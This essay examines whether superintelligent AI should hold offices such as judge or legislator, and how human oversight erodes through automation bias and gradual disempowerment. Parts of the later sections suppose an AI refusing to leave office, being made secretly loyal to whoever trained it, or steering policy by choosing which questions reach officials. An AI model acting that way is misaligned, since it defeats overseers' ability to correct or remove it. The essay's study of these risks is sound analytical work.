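The case for keeping a role human is strongest for *legislators*. They decide what a country should aim for, and no test of ability can settle citizens' disagreements about that. The role-reversal argument also has some force, because a legislator who votes to raise fuel tax will have to pay it too. But the case is much stronger against an unelected machine than an elected one. If voters could choose a machine for a fixed term, understand its reasons and vote it out, it would meet most of the demands of representation and equal standing. The main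 remaining objections would be that nobody could punish it for abusing its power and that it wouldn't have to live under its own laws.

Most of this also applies to a *head of government*, who often has to act quickly and in secret. Citizens may not learn the reasons for a military raid until months later, so it is especially important that somebody answers for it. Voters also need to be able to remove a leader in practice, and they could be less confident of removing a machine far cleverer than themselves than of removing a prime minister.

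A *judge*, by contrast, is not supposed to act for constituents and sometimes has to rule against what most people want. Many countries deliberately make it hard to remove a judge over an unpopular verdict, so accountability works mainly through published reasons and appeals. Role reversal matters most when someone could go to prison, and much less when two companies are arguing about a late delivery of steel. If both companies agreed in advance to let a machine settle the dispute, it is hard to say who would have a complaint.

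None of the five arguments gives a strong reason to require a human *chief executive* at an ordinary company, such as a biscuit maker. The owners can choose who runs their business, subject to company law, and nobody has to work there or buy the biscuits. If the factory poisons a river, a human board can answer for it. Most objections to an AI chief executive would therefore be about performance or taste.

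Some companies do more than sell things, however. Lazar argues that social media companies govern when they police what people may say online, so they owe their users explanations and perhaps some say in the rules. But the same complaint applies to human chief executives, whom the users didn't elect either. Keeping a human in the job therefore wouldn't solve the problem, though a machine might make it worse.

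When a *tax assessor* calculates what someone owes under settled rules, none of the arguments requires a human. A legislature has authorised the tax, the taxpayer can check the sum, and the head of the agency can answer for mistakes. A machine may even be preferable, because taxpayers don't have to win its favour. Choosing whom to investigate is more sensitive. Danaher's demand for reasons applies there, but a machine could meet it by giving reasons that people can check.

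Human assessors have a better claim to the role when they use discretion. Suppose a widow files her tax return late because her husband was dying, and the law allows the assessor to waive the £100 penalty. The assessor's decision is then a little like a judge's, so the argument about mercy applies. But with £100 at stake, the widow may care more about getting a quick answer than about who gives it.

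## What is the case for letting a better system hold such roles?

If a machine would do a job better, keeping a person in it harms someone. Suppose a country's courts convict 400 innocent people a year, and a machine judge would convict only 100 without letting more guilty people go free. Keeping human judges would then mean 300 more wrongful convictions a year. A man serving six years for a crime he didn't commit could fairly ask why he should lose those years for the sake of other people's belief that humans should judge humans.

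A defender of human judges could answer that the prisoner benefits too, as a citizen who shares in self-government, but that benefit would have to be very large to make up for six years in prison.

The machine would also convict some innocent people. A human judge might have acquitted some of them, and those people could complain about the switch. But before trial, nobody knows which judge would get their case wrong, and the average innocent defendant's risk of conviction would fall by three-quarters. Most innocent people would presumably choose the machine.

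The prisoner's complaint is a good reason to appoint the machine, but doesn't explain why anyone would have to obey it. The philosopher Joseph Raz has a theory of how better decisions can create a right to be obeyed.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that authorities serve people by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Under his *normal justification thesis*, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the usual way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" if he treats A's instructions as binding than if he tries to follow those reasons directly.

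Suppose a woman takes a blood thinner and has to adjust the dose every day. Too little could cause a stroke and too much could cause bleeding, so she already has a strong reason to get it right. If she would choose the right dose on 70 days out of 100 and a machine would choose it on 95, then by Raz's thesis the machine has authority over her doses.

Raz thinks the machine's instructions should replace the patient's own judgment about her doses. If she follows the machine except on ten days when she feels sure it is wrong, and it is right on eight of those days, she ends up with 89 correct doses instead of the 95 she would get if she always followed it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues instead that people should weigh an AI system's answer together with all their other evidence. The patient might know, for example, that she was sick just after taking this morning's tablet. But someone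 who weighed the evidence well would still follow a much better machine almost every time.

A superintelligent adviser could satisfy Raz's thesis for more people than any existing government does. Raz accepts that a pharmacologist who knows more about a drug than the government does may not be bound by the government's judgment of its safety, but a superintelligence would know more than the pharmacologist too.

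Raz also sets an *independence condition*, which limits the thesis to matters where getting the right answer is more important than making up one's own mind. The woman loses nothing important by letting a machine choose her dose. But the machine would have no authority to choose her husband, even if it could pick one who would make her happier than the one she would choose, because making that choice herself matters more than getting the best husband.

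Some political questions are like setting a dose. Few people want to work out for themselves how much arsenic is safe in drinking water. Whether a region should become independent is more like choosing whom to marry, and its people may be entitled to decide even if they decide badly. However, no single voter decides on independence the way she decides whom to marry. If three million people vote and she is on the losing side, she gets an outcome she didn't choose, having had only a small share in her community's decision.

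Some philosophers value this share because it lets people see their society as their own work. They worry, as Lechterman explains in *The Perfect Politician*, that people ruled by AI would feel alienated from the world it created, even if it reliably served their interests. The man in prison would probably accept this in exchange for a dramatic fall in injustice, and Lechterman says many people might.

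### Good advice and binding orders

Raz's thesis seems to give experts too much power. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines an expert whose instructions would help someone look after their own interests. Ignoring her might be foolish, but it wouldn't wrong her, and she would have no right to demand obedience. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis also fails to explain when a democratic government is legitimate. Similarly, Lazar argues that an explanation showing a decision was justified does not show that the right body made it or that it followed a proper procedure.

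These objections only slightly weaken the case for a machine adviser, but they are much more serious for a machine that can send people to prison for disobeying it.

People also need some way of telling that an authority deserves obedience. Raz's version of this requirement, which Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. In the woman's case, blood tests would soon show whether the machine's doses were working. Lazar accepts that opaque advice is easier to tolerate in medicine, because researchers can measure its accuracy in trials.

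Governments are harder to check, as the country-year calculations showed. Rost (2026) adds in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent ruler would change the conditions people need to make a comparison, and might influence the statistics they use to judge it. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measure anything worth having. Raz's thesis could then be true of a machine without anyone being able to confirm it.

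### Do only results count?

Richard Arneson, a leading instrumentalist, argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that political systems should be chosen by how just their results are. Voting gives people a little power over one another, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. On his view, democracy is justified if it works better than the alternatives, and it would lose that justification if a machine worked better still. Lechterman concludes that a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand political decisions to the machine once engineers had dealt with bias, hacking and manipulation.

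Jason Brennan gives a different argument for epistocracy, starting with juries. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he argues that a defendant should not lose his liberty because the jurors ignored the evidence. Voters also impose serious decisions on other people, so Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under the choices of an incompetent electorate.

In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelović wants AI to help replace democracy with a mixed system, in which voters make some decisions and expert bodies make others. He answers the objection that restricting the vote treats some people as inferior by pointing out that children can't vote, yet nobody thinks their lives matter less. The comparison is imperfect because children grow up and get the vote, whereas adults whom a machine had outclassed would never catch up.

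The effect of Brennan's argument on human officials depends on whether the standard of competence is fixed. If it is, a careful human judge remains competent after a better machine arrives. If competence means doing nearly as well as the best available decision-maker, a superintelligence would make every human judge and legislator incompetent. Standards do rise in other professions, and a surgeon who operated today as surgeons did in 1950 would lose her licence.

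### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls inferring authority from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy*. A surgeon may be an expert, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

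Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another basis for its authority. He thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. The views of vicious or crazy people don't qualify, but some views that are simply mistaken do. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, atheists could still object to laws that rested on Catholic doctrine.

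Estlund applied this test to votes for experts in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He argued that citizens might reasonably doubt that college graduates or economists would rule better than everyone else, given the history of such claims. He only had to show that a reasonable person could have these doubts, not that they were correct.

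Brennan agrees that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to rule, according to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about his reply. He relies on the more modest principle that incompetent people should not hold power over others. This avoids inferring a right to rule from expertise, but leaves open who should replace the incompetent. If the standard of competence rose as machines improved, no person could meet it, and a machine would get the job by default.

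### An expert with no interests of its own

Estlund was writing about human experts, and his reply might be weaker against a machine. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to epistocracy, or rule by the wise. Citizens will reasonably disagree about who is wiser (the *disagreement objection*), and the wiser group may be biased, even unintentionally (the *demographic objection*).

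The demographic objection is weaker when applied to a machine. Economists have salaries, houses and children at particular schools, and may unconsciously favour people like themselves, but a machine has no salary, house or children. Lechterman points out that it also wouldn't live among its subjects or enjoy a dictator's privileges. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues more broadly that standards of legitimacy developed for human rulers apply somewhat less strongly to algorithms.

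But a machine can have biases without having interests. It might favour the company that built it or the groups that wrote most of its training data. On Estlund's view, a farmer who distrusted a system from a Californian technology company would need only a reasonable suspicion that it was biased against farmers, not proof.

The disagreement objection is stronger for moral questions than for factual ones. If a system had proved famous theorems and beaten every forecaster for ten years, it would be hard to deny that it was better at predicting unemployment, but no similar record could persuade everyone that it was right about abortion. People who disagreed with it would be in the same position as the atheists who object to the pope.

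In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues that obeying an expert doesn't help if finding the right expert is as hard as answering the original question. Different citizens may also have reason to trust different experts, in which case no expert has authority over all of them. If two superintelligent systems disagreed about the minimum wage, citizens would need a way to choose between them, such as an election.

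Estlund's reply therefore becomes much weaker on questions of fact if people can check the machine's record and its builder's influence, but it remains strong on questions of value.

His theory also leaves room for machines to hold authority. He doesn't think democracy's authority comes from fairness alone, because tossing a coin would be fair too. He compares democratic laws to jury verdicts, which bind people even when they are wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. He accepts that some procedures might be more accurate than democracy, and conjectures only that no undemocratic procedure could be shown to serve justice better in terms acceptable to every qualified point of view.

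Suppose a machine did satisfy them all. Under Estlund's theory of *normative consent*, people can't always escape authority by refusing it. If you owe a friend a day's help cleaning his garage, and it would be wrong to refuse to work under his direction, you have to follow his directions even if you do refuse. In the same way, if a machine judge would spare hundreds of innocent defendants, its verdicts might bind people who wrongly rejected it. Estlund, the best-known critic of rule by experts, could therefore support rule by a machine, but only once no reasonable doubt about it remained.

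### Machines with a mandate

Citizens could avoid much of this argument by giving a machine authority themselves. People have already proposed chatbots as politicians. Lechterman mentions Alisa, proposed as a candidate against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and SAM, a similar project in New Zealand. He doubts that a chatbot could negotiate with other politicians, manage staff and sit on committees without human supervision. His objection to chatbots is fair, but a superintelligence could do all of these things.

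The physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving every citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's views, and letting the bots negotiate laws with each other, which would avoid putting a single machine in charge. Lechterman notes that critics could fault the plan for leaving out debate between neighbours, which often changes people's minds.

Central banks are a more practical model. Elected governments let them set interest rates because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. As Rost explains, the banks publish minutes and testify to legislatures, and politicians appoint their leaders. Rost describes how a superintelligence could hold a similarly limited role, with a defined task such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions would keep all their other powers. They could suspend or dissolve the role, and would have to renew it regularly.

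A legislature could create such a role without asking the public to vote on the software. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. If he is right, it might be better to authorise a machine through existing democratic institutions than to involve everyone directly.

The best case for a machine in office is that voters chose it, because their choice answers Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss. But voters must also be able to remove it.

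Rost doubts that they could be sure of this. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature that understands monetary policy. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so the checks could all fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of serious abuses. All three would miss an abuse only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if they failed independently, but 20% of the time if they failed in the same cases.

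Rome gave Cincinnatus almost unlimited power in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it in sixteen days and resigned. But he was one man among people who expected him to leave, and he would have faced consequences for refusing. A superintelligence might leave office only if its goals favoured leaving, or if engineers had made resistance impossible. Rost reports that nobody has demonstrated such a safeguard for superintelligent systems.

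Voters would also need power over whoever built the machine. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) discusses the danger that AI will concentrate power in political leaders or parties. A company could gain such power too. If one company supplied AI judges to 30 countries, it could change sentencing in all of them with a single update. Doing that with human judges would require corrupting thousands of them in secret. Public ownership would remove the company's power but might give it to the government of the day, and courts should depend on the government least of all.

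Nobody can yet be certain that a very capable system has the goals its developers intended. Rost assumes that the superintelligence at least tries to do its job, since otherwise no constitution would help much.

Even a small risk of betrayal could outweigh the machine's advantages. Over ten years, the machine judge would spare about 3,000 innocent people. If there were a 1% chance that it, or someone who had seized control of it, would unjustly imprison 500,000 people in that time, the expected harm would be 5,000 unjust imprisonments. This is a serious answer to the man in prison, but perhaps a temporary one, because the estimated risk might fall far below 1% as evidence about the system improves. It is also a weak argument against letting a machine decide parking appeals, where betrayal could do far less harm.

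### Advice, appeals and a choice of judge

The most cautious compromise is to let machines advise the people who make the decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, the secret risk-scoring program, to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and required warnings about the program's limits. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) similarly argues for keeping language models out of formal political decisions while using them in public debate. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that AI should inform voting but not replace it, because voting makes people's equality concrete. Anyone can see that each ballot counts once, but few could check how an AI system had combined millions of opinions.

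If the machine only advises, people keep the final say, but they lose some of its benefit whenever they wrongly overrule it. The woman who trusted her own judgment over the machine's on ten days missed the correct dose on six of them. In a criminal court, similar mistakes would lead to wrong verdicts.

A second compromise is to let the machine decide and give people a right of appeal to a human. Suppose a machine rejects 10,000 benefit claims, 100 of them wrongly, and 1,000 people appeal, including all 100 who were wrongly rejected. If human judges get 90% of the appeals right, they correct 90 mistakes but also wrongly reverse 90 of the 900 correct rejections, so there are still 100 mistakes. If they got 95% right, there would be 50.

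Appeals to human judges therefore don't necessarily make decisions more accurate, but they do give claimants a person who is accountable to them. They would probably work best if the judges looked for facts the machine didn't have, such as a missing medical letter, instead of deciding the whole case again.

Courts could also let each defendant choose between a human and a machine judge. That would respect both defendants who want the most accurate verdict and those who think only a human should judge them. Many American defendants can already make a similar choice by giving up their right to a jury and having a judge decide.

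A defendant's choice between a machine and a human judge could become evidence of guilt or innocence. If the machine were more accurate, innocent defendants would tend to choose it, and guilty ones would tend to prefer a human judge, who might make a mistake. Human judges would notice that most of the defendants they tried were guilty. An innocent person who chose a human judge because he objected to machines on principle would then look suspicious from the start.

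### Can people choose the aims and machines the means?

A more ambitious compromise would let voters choose the goals and leave the machine to work out how to achieve them. Keeping the choice of goals with voters seems to solve the problem of values.

In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. A machine could replace the committee and work to the same target.

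But suppose oil prices jump and inflation rises. The machine finds two ways to bring it back to 2%:

| Plan | Inflation above target (years 1, 2, 3) | Unemployment above normal (years 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2, 0, 0 points | 3, 0, 0 points |
| Slow | 3, 2, 1 points | 1, 1, 1 points |

Both plans reach the target, so the target can't settle which is better. The government would also have to say how much it cares about unemployment. Economists often do this with a formula that adds up the damage over the years:

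damage = sum of (inflation gap)² + λ × sum of (unemployment gap)²

The fast plan does damage of 4 + 9λ and the slow plan 14 + 3λ, where λ is the weight on unemployment. The fast plan does less damage if λ is 1 (13 against 17), but the slow plan does less if λ is 2 (20 against 22). The choice of plan therefore depends on how bad it is to be out of work, even though it looked like a technical question about means.

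Parliament could set λ in advance. But the formula ignores who loses their job, and it ignores that high interest rates help savers and hurt people with mortgages. Parliament could add a weight for each effect like these, but it would have to think of every one beforehand.

Health budgets have the same problem. Suppose ministers tell a machine to buy as many years of healthy life as possible. With £10 million, it could give 500 older patients two more healthy years each, or 15 children 60 more each. The first option buys 1,000 years and the second buys 900, so the machine funds the older patients. Many voters would be horrified, including some who had thought the goal sensible. They might not have realised that they cared about giving everyone a chance to grow up until they saw the machine's choice.

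Arandjelović wants to replace democracy, but he accepts that science can't settle how to weigh one life against another, or the cost of building materials against the safety of future residents. A machine could still help a great deal by showing what people would give up under each option and who would be affected. People could then revise their aims as they learned more.

People can set an aim and leave the means to a better system for a while, when the aim is easy to measure and the side effects are small or familiar. One example is checking that water contains less arsenic than the legal limit. For larger decisions, people would have to choose again whenever the available means forced them to trade one thing they valued for another.

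A health service makes thousands of such choices a week, far more than ministers could consider. The machine would have to settle most of them itself and select a few for people to decide. It could then influence policy a great deal just by choosing which questions and options to give them.

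## If people keep the office, do they keep the decision?

A health minister who decides only the cases that a machine passes up to her still has her title and the legal power to overrule it, but she could end up approving whatever it recommends.

### How a minister becomes a signatory

Suppose the machine answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, such as whether a drug is safe enough to license. The minister alone would get 80% right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

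machine right, minister wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

minister right, machine wrong: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

They therefore disagree on 23% of questions, and the machine is right in about 83% of those disagreements. If the machine's accuracy rose to 99%, it would be right in 96% of disagreements. Unless the minister had information that the machine lacked, she would make the fewest mistakes by always accepting its answer.

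Officials could check the machine's reasoning, but checking is slow. A benefits officer who had to sign 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day would have about two minutes for each. If a proper review took 45 minutes, she could examine nine cases and would have to sign the other 191 more or less unread. If 1% of the recommendations were wrong, there would be two mistakes a day, and she would find one roughly every 11 days. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has made the same complaint about real overseers, who have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the university's Ford School (2025).

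The minister also has political reasons not to overrule the machine. If patients die after she follows its advice, she can tell parliament that she took the best advice available, but if they die after she rejects it, the opposition will quote that advice against her. She may get no credit for a correct override, because often nobody finds out what would have happened if she had followed the advice.

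People also stop checking what they approve. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, either by accepting bad advice or by missing a problem the machine didn't flag. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of requests.

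Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated checker caught 89%, according to the developer website Hyrax. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting the automated checker, so it had a reason to publish a comparison that made the human testers look bad, but tired people would be expected to catch less as a session went on.

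### Do people improve the machine's decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the typical assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

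One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, overrule the AI when it is right.

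Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read them. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. They did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, although fewer than a tenth of the results included a test of the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

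When the law reserves an office for people, nobody can leave the decision to AI alone, so it matters more whether people decide better with AI advice than without it, and they do. But a superintelligent adviser would be stronger than the office-holder at nearly everything, and when the AI was stronger, human involvement made results worse than AI alone. The office-holder could avoid most of that loss by deferring to the AI more often, but one who always deferred would only be signing its decisions.

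Governments still treat human review as a standard safeguard. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds this safeguard in the White House's AI policy framework and in new state legislation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and usually make things worse when they override an algorithm. It also finds that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

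Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit that case for public approval. This would delay useful systems as well as bad ones, but it would at least make the agency find out whether its reviewers can catch mistakes.

### Blame without control

An official who can't control a system may still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of its examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor. The operators relied on misleading readings, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps.

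Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes, and its designers had left the operators to guess at the water level.

A minister who signs a machine's decisions could be in a similar position. If she couldn't realistically have decided otherwise, her resignation would give the victims of a mistake someone to blame, while the people who built and configured the machine kept their jobs.

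### When a government no longer needs its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about the same loss of control across a whole society. The part of their argument that concerns governments goes roughly like this:

1. Governments serve citizens partly because of elections, and partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI could do most of this work, and governments that refused to use it would fall behind their rivals.
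3. A government that didn't need its citizens would have less reason to look after them, and they would have less power to make it do so.
4. People could therefore keep their votes and offices but permanently lose their influence over what the state does.

Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Norway is a counterexample, since it has remained a democracy through decades of enormous oil revenue. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

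*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the loss could become permanent. Institutions bypass human judgment because it is slow and expensive, so officials get less practice. Eventually they don't know enough to challenge the machine's decisions.

People might even enjoy giving up the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations, users rated those with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. The paper does not count all deference as disempowerment. By its standard, a minister can accept a machine's estimate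 of a drug's side effects without being disempowered, but she may be disempowered if she lets it decide what she cares about.

### Soldiers who say no

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is more concerned with a small group seizing power deliberately. Such a group has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin with the help of rebel troops, but civil servants would not carry out his orders and workers went on strike. He gave up within a week. If AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, someone like Kapp would not need their cooperation.

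Replacing many people with copies of one AI system also makes the decisions less independent. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If 20 copies of an AI system with the same 10% chance of refusing replace them, and all respond alike, the chance is 10%.

Human refusal is an unreliable protection, though. Soldiers have obeyed many terrible orders, and officials can obstruct an elected government whose policies they dislike. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than people do. However, whoever controlled the training could remove that safeguard from every copy at once, or make the systems secretly loyal to them. A government would need a way to rule out both before it replaced its army with AI.

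### Would everyone lose power?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that disempowerment would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. He argues that people would still own the companies and hold the offices, and could tax whatever AI earned. Most citizens might lose their influence, but a small group of owners and officials would keep theirs unless the AI systems had goals that these people didn't want. He also expects that people would have time to respond because the problem would be gradual. If AI had the right goals, he thinks refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

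Formal power does not always bring real power, however. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how much they collect. An owner or a president could become a figurehead in the same way. But British kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his, and Parliament had him beheaded.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of conflict. They describe how each loss of human influence leads to the next, but not how people might organise to reverse it. That possibility is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable. Resistance might still fail, because strikes only work when someone depends on the strikers' labour.

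Laws might still protect people who had nothing left to withhold. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this protection lasts only if an AI system would lose enough by breaking the law, relative to what it can produce. Otherwise, people depend on the goals of whoever enforces the law.

Davidson's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that every human would lose power. It gives ordinary voters little reason for reassurance, since they would still lose influence, either to machines or to a few of the machines' owners.

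### What would keep the decision real?

The simplest remedy is more time. The benefits office would need about 22 officials to examine all 200 cases properly. A parliament passes far fewer laws, so it could spend weeks on each one. An air-defence commander may have only minutes, and a country that always waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't.

*Independent advice* would help officials decide which cases to examine. Suppose the benefits office buys a second system from another developer, and each system is wrong in 1% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the systems disagree on four cases a day, which one official can examine thoroughly. But similar training could cause the same mistakes in both. If they shared half of their mistakes, they would disagree on only two cases a day and agree on one wrong answer that nobody would examine. The office would also have to pay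 for both systems.

Officials need their own skills to settle such disagreements. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots lost control of the plane. All 228 people on board died, although Elish notes that the fatal error would have been easy to fix. Officials could stay in practice by deciding some cases without the machine, but the people in those cases would face a higher risk of a mistake.

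A veto means little if nobody dares to use it, but a quota for using it would be worse. If officials had to override 5% of the 200 daily recommendations, they would override ten, and because only two are wrong, they would reject at least eight correct ones. It would be better to protect officials who give a reason for their veto, especially on questions of value, such as whether to keep a small rural hospital open. Some vetoes would still be foolish or prejudiced, and the public would have to live with the results.

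Another option is to *let only people choose the aims*. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but people seem to examine a plan more closely than the many steps that follow. The drawback is that most of the steps go unexamined, including any that trade one aim against another.

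Finally, governments could *limit what the machine can do*. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would build powerful tools under human control instead of superintelligence. Altman and Brockman also base their proposed limits on whether people can still monitor the models.

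Capability limits most directly address the cause of the problem, because human reviewers add most when they are better at the task than the machine. They may also have the biggest drawbacks. A country that refused to build the machine judge described earlier would accept 300 more wrongful convictions a year and would have to persuade its rivals to observe the same limits.

### How could anyone tell that control had gone?

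*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people have real control only if they can in practice, through appropriate institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. An auditor could look for several signs that the people in an office no longer have this control.

The most obvious measure is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that officials reject. Green discusses guidance under which officials who routinely agree with a system may count as having automated the decision. But suppose a machine makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases. One official corrects all ten, while another overrides ten cases at random. Both override 1% of cases, but the first leaves no mistakes and the second leaves about 20. A rate near zero could likewise mean either that nobody is checking or that officials check carefully and find nothing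 wrong.

The auditor could therefore ask *whether overrides improve outcomes*. This would distinguish the two officials if somebody eventually learned the right answers, but often nobody does. If a judge overrules a machine and keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can observe whether the suspect would have committed a crime on bail. The measure is also misleading when the disagreement is about values. A minister who keeps the rural hospital open may reduce the number of healthy years the budget buys and still be making the kind of choice voters elected her to make.

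Other signs have similar weaknesses:

| Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Officials miss mistakes that auditors have planted | They may catch obvious planted mistakes and still miss subtle real ones |
| Officials spend only seconds on each case | An expert can be quick, and a bored official can leave a file open for an hour |
| The office can't work when the machine is off | A hospital can't work without electricity either, but the power company doesn't run it |
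| Nobody has changed the machine's aims for years | People may be content with them, while frequent changes may be trivial |

An auditor could also check whether an elected government's policy changes when voters choose a different party. If a new government had campaigned for lower taxes and more prisons, but the machine's recommendations and the ministers' decisions stayed the same, the election would seem to have changed very little. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a recession that left no money for either promise, so the auditor would have to find out whether ministers had asked for the changes and, if so, what happened.
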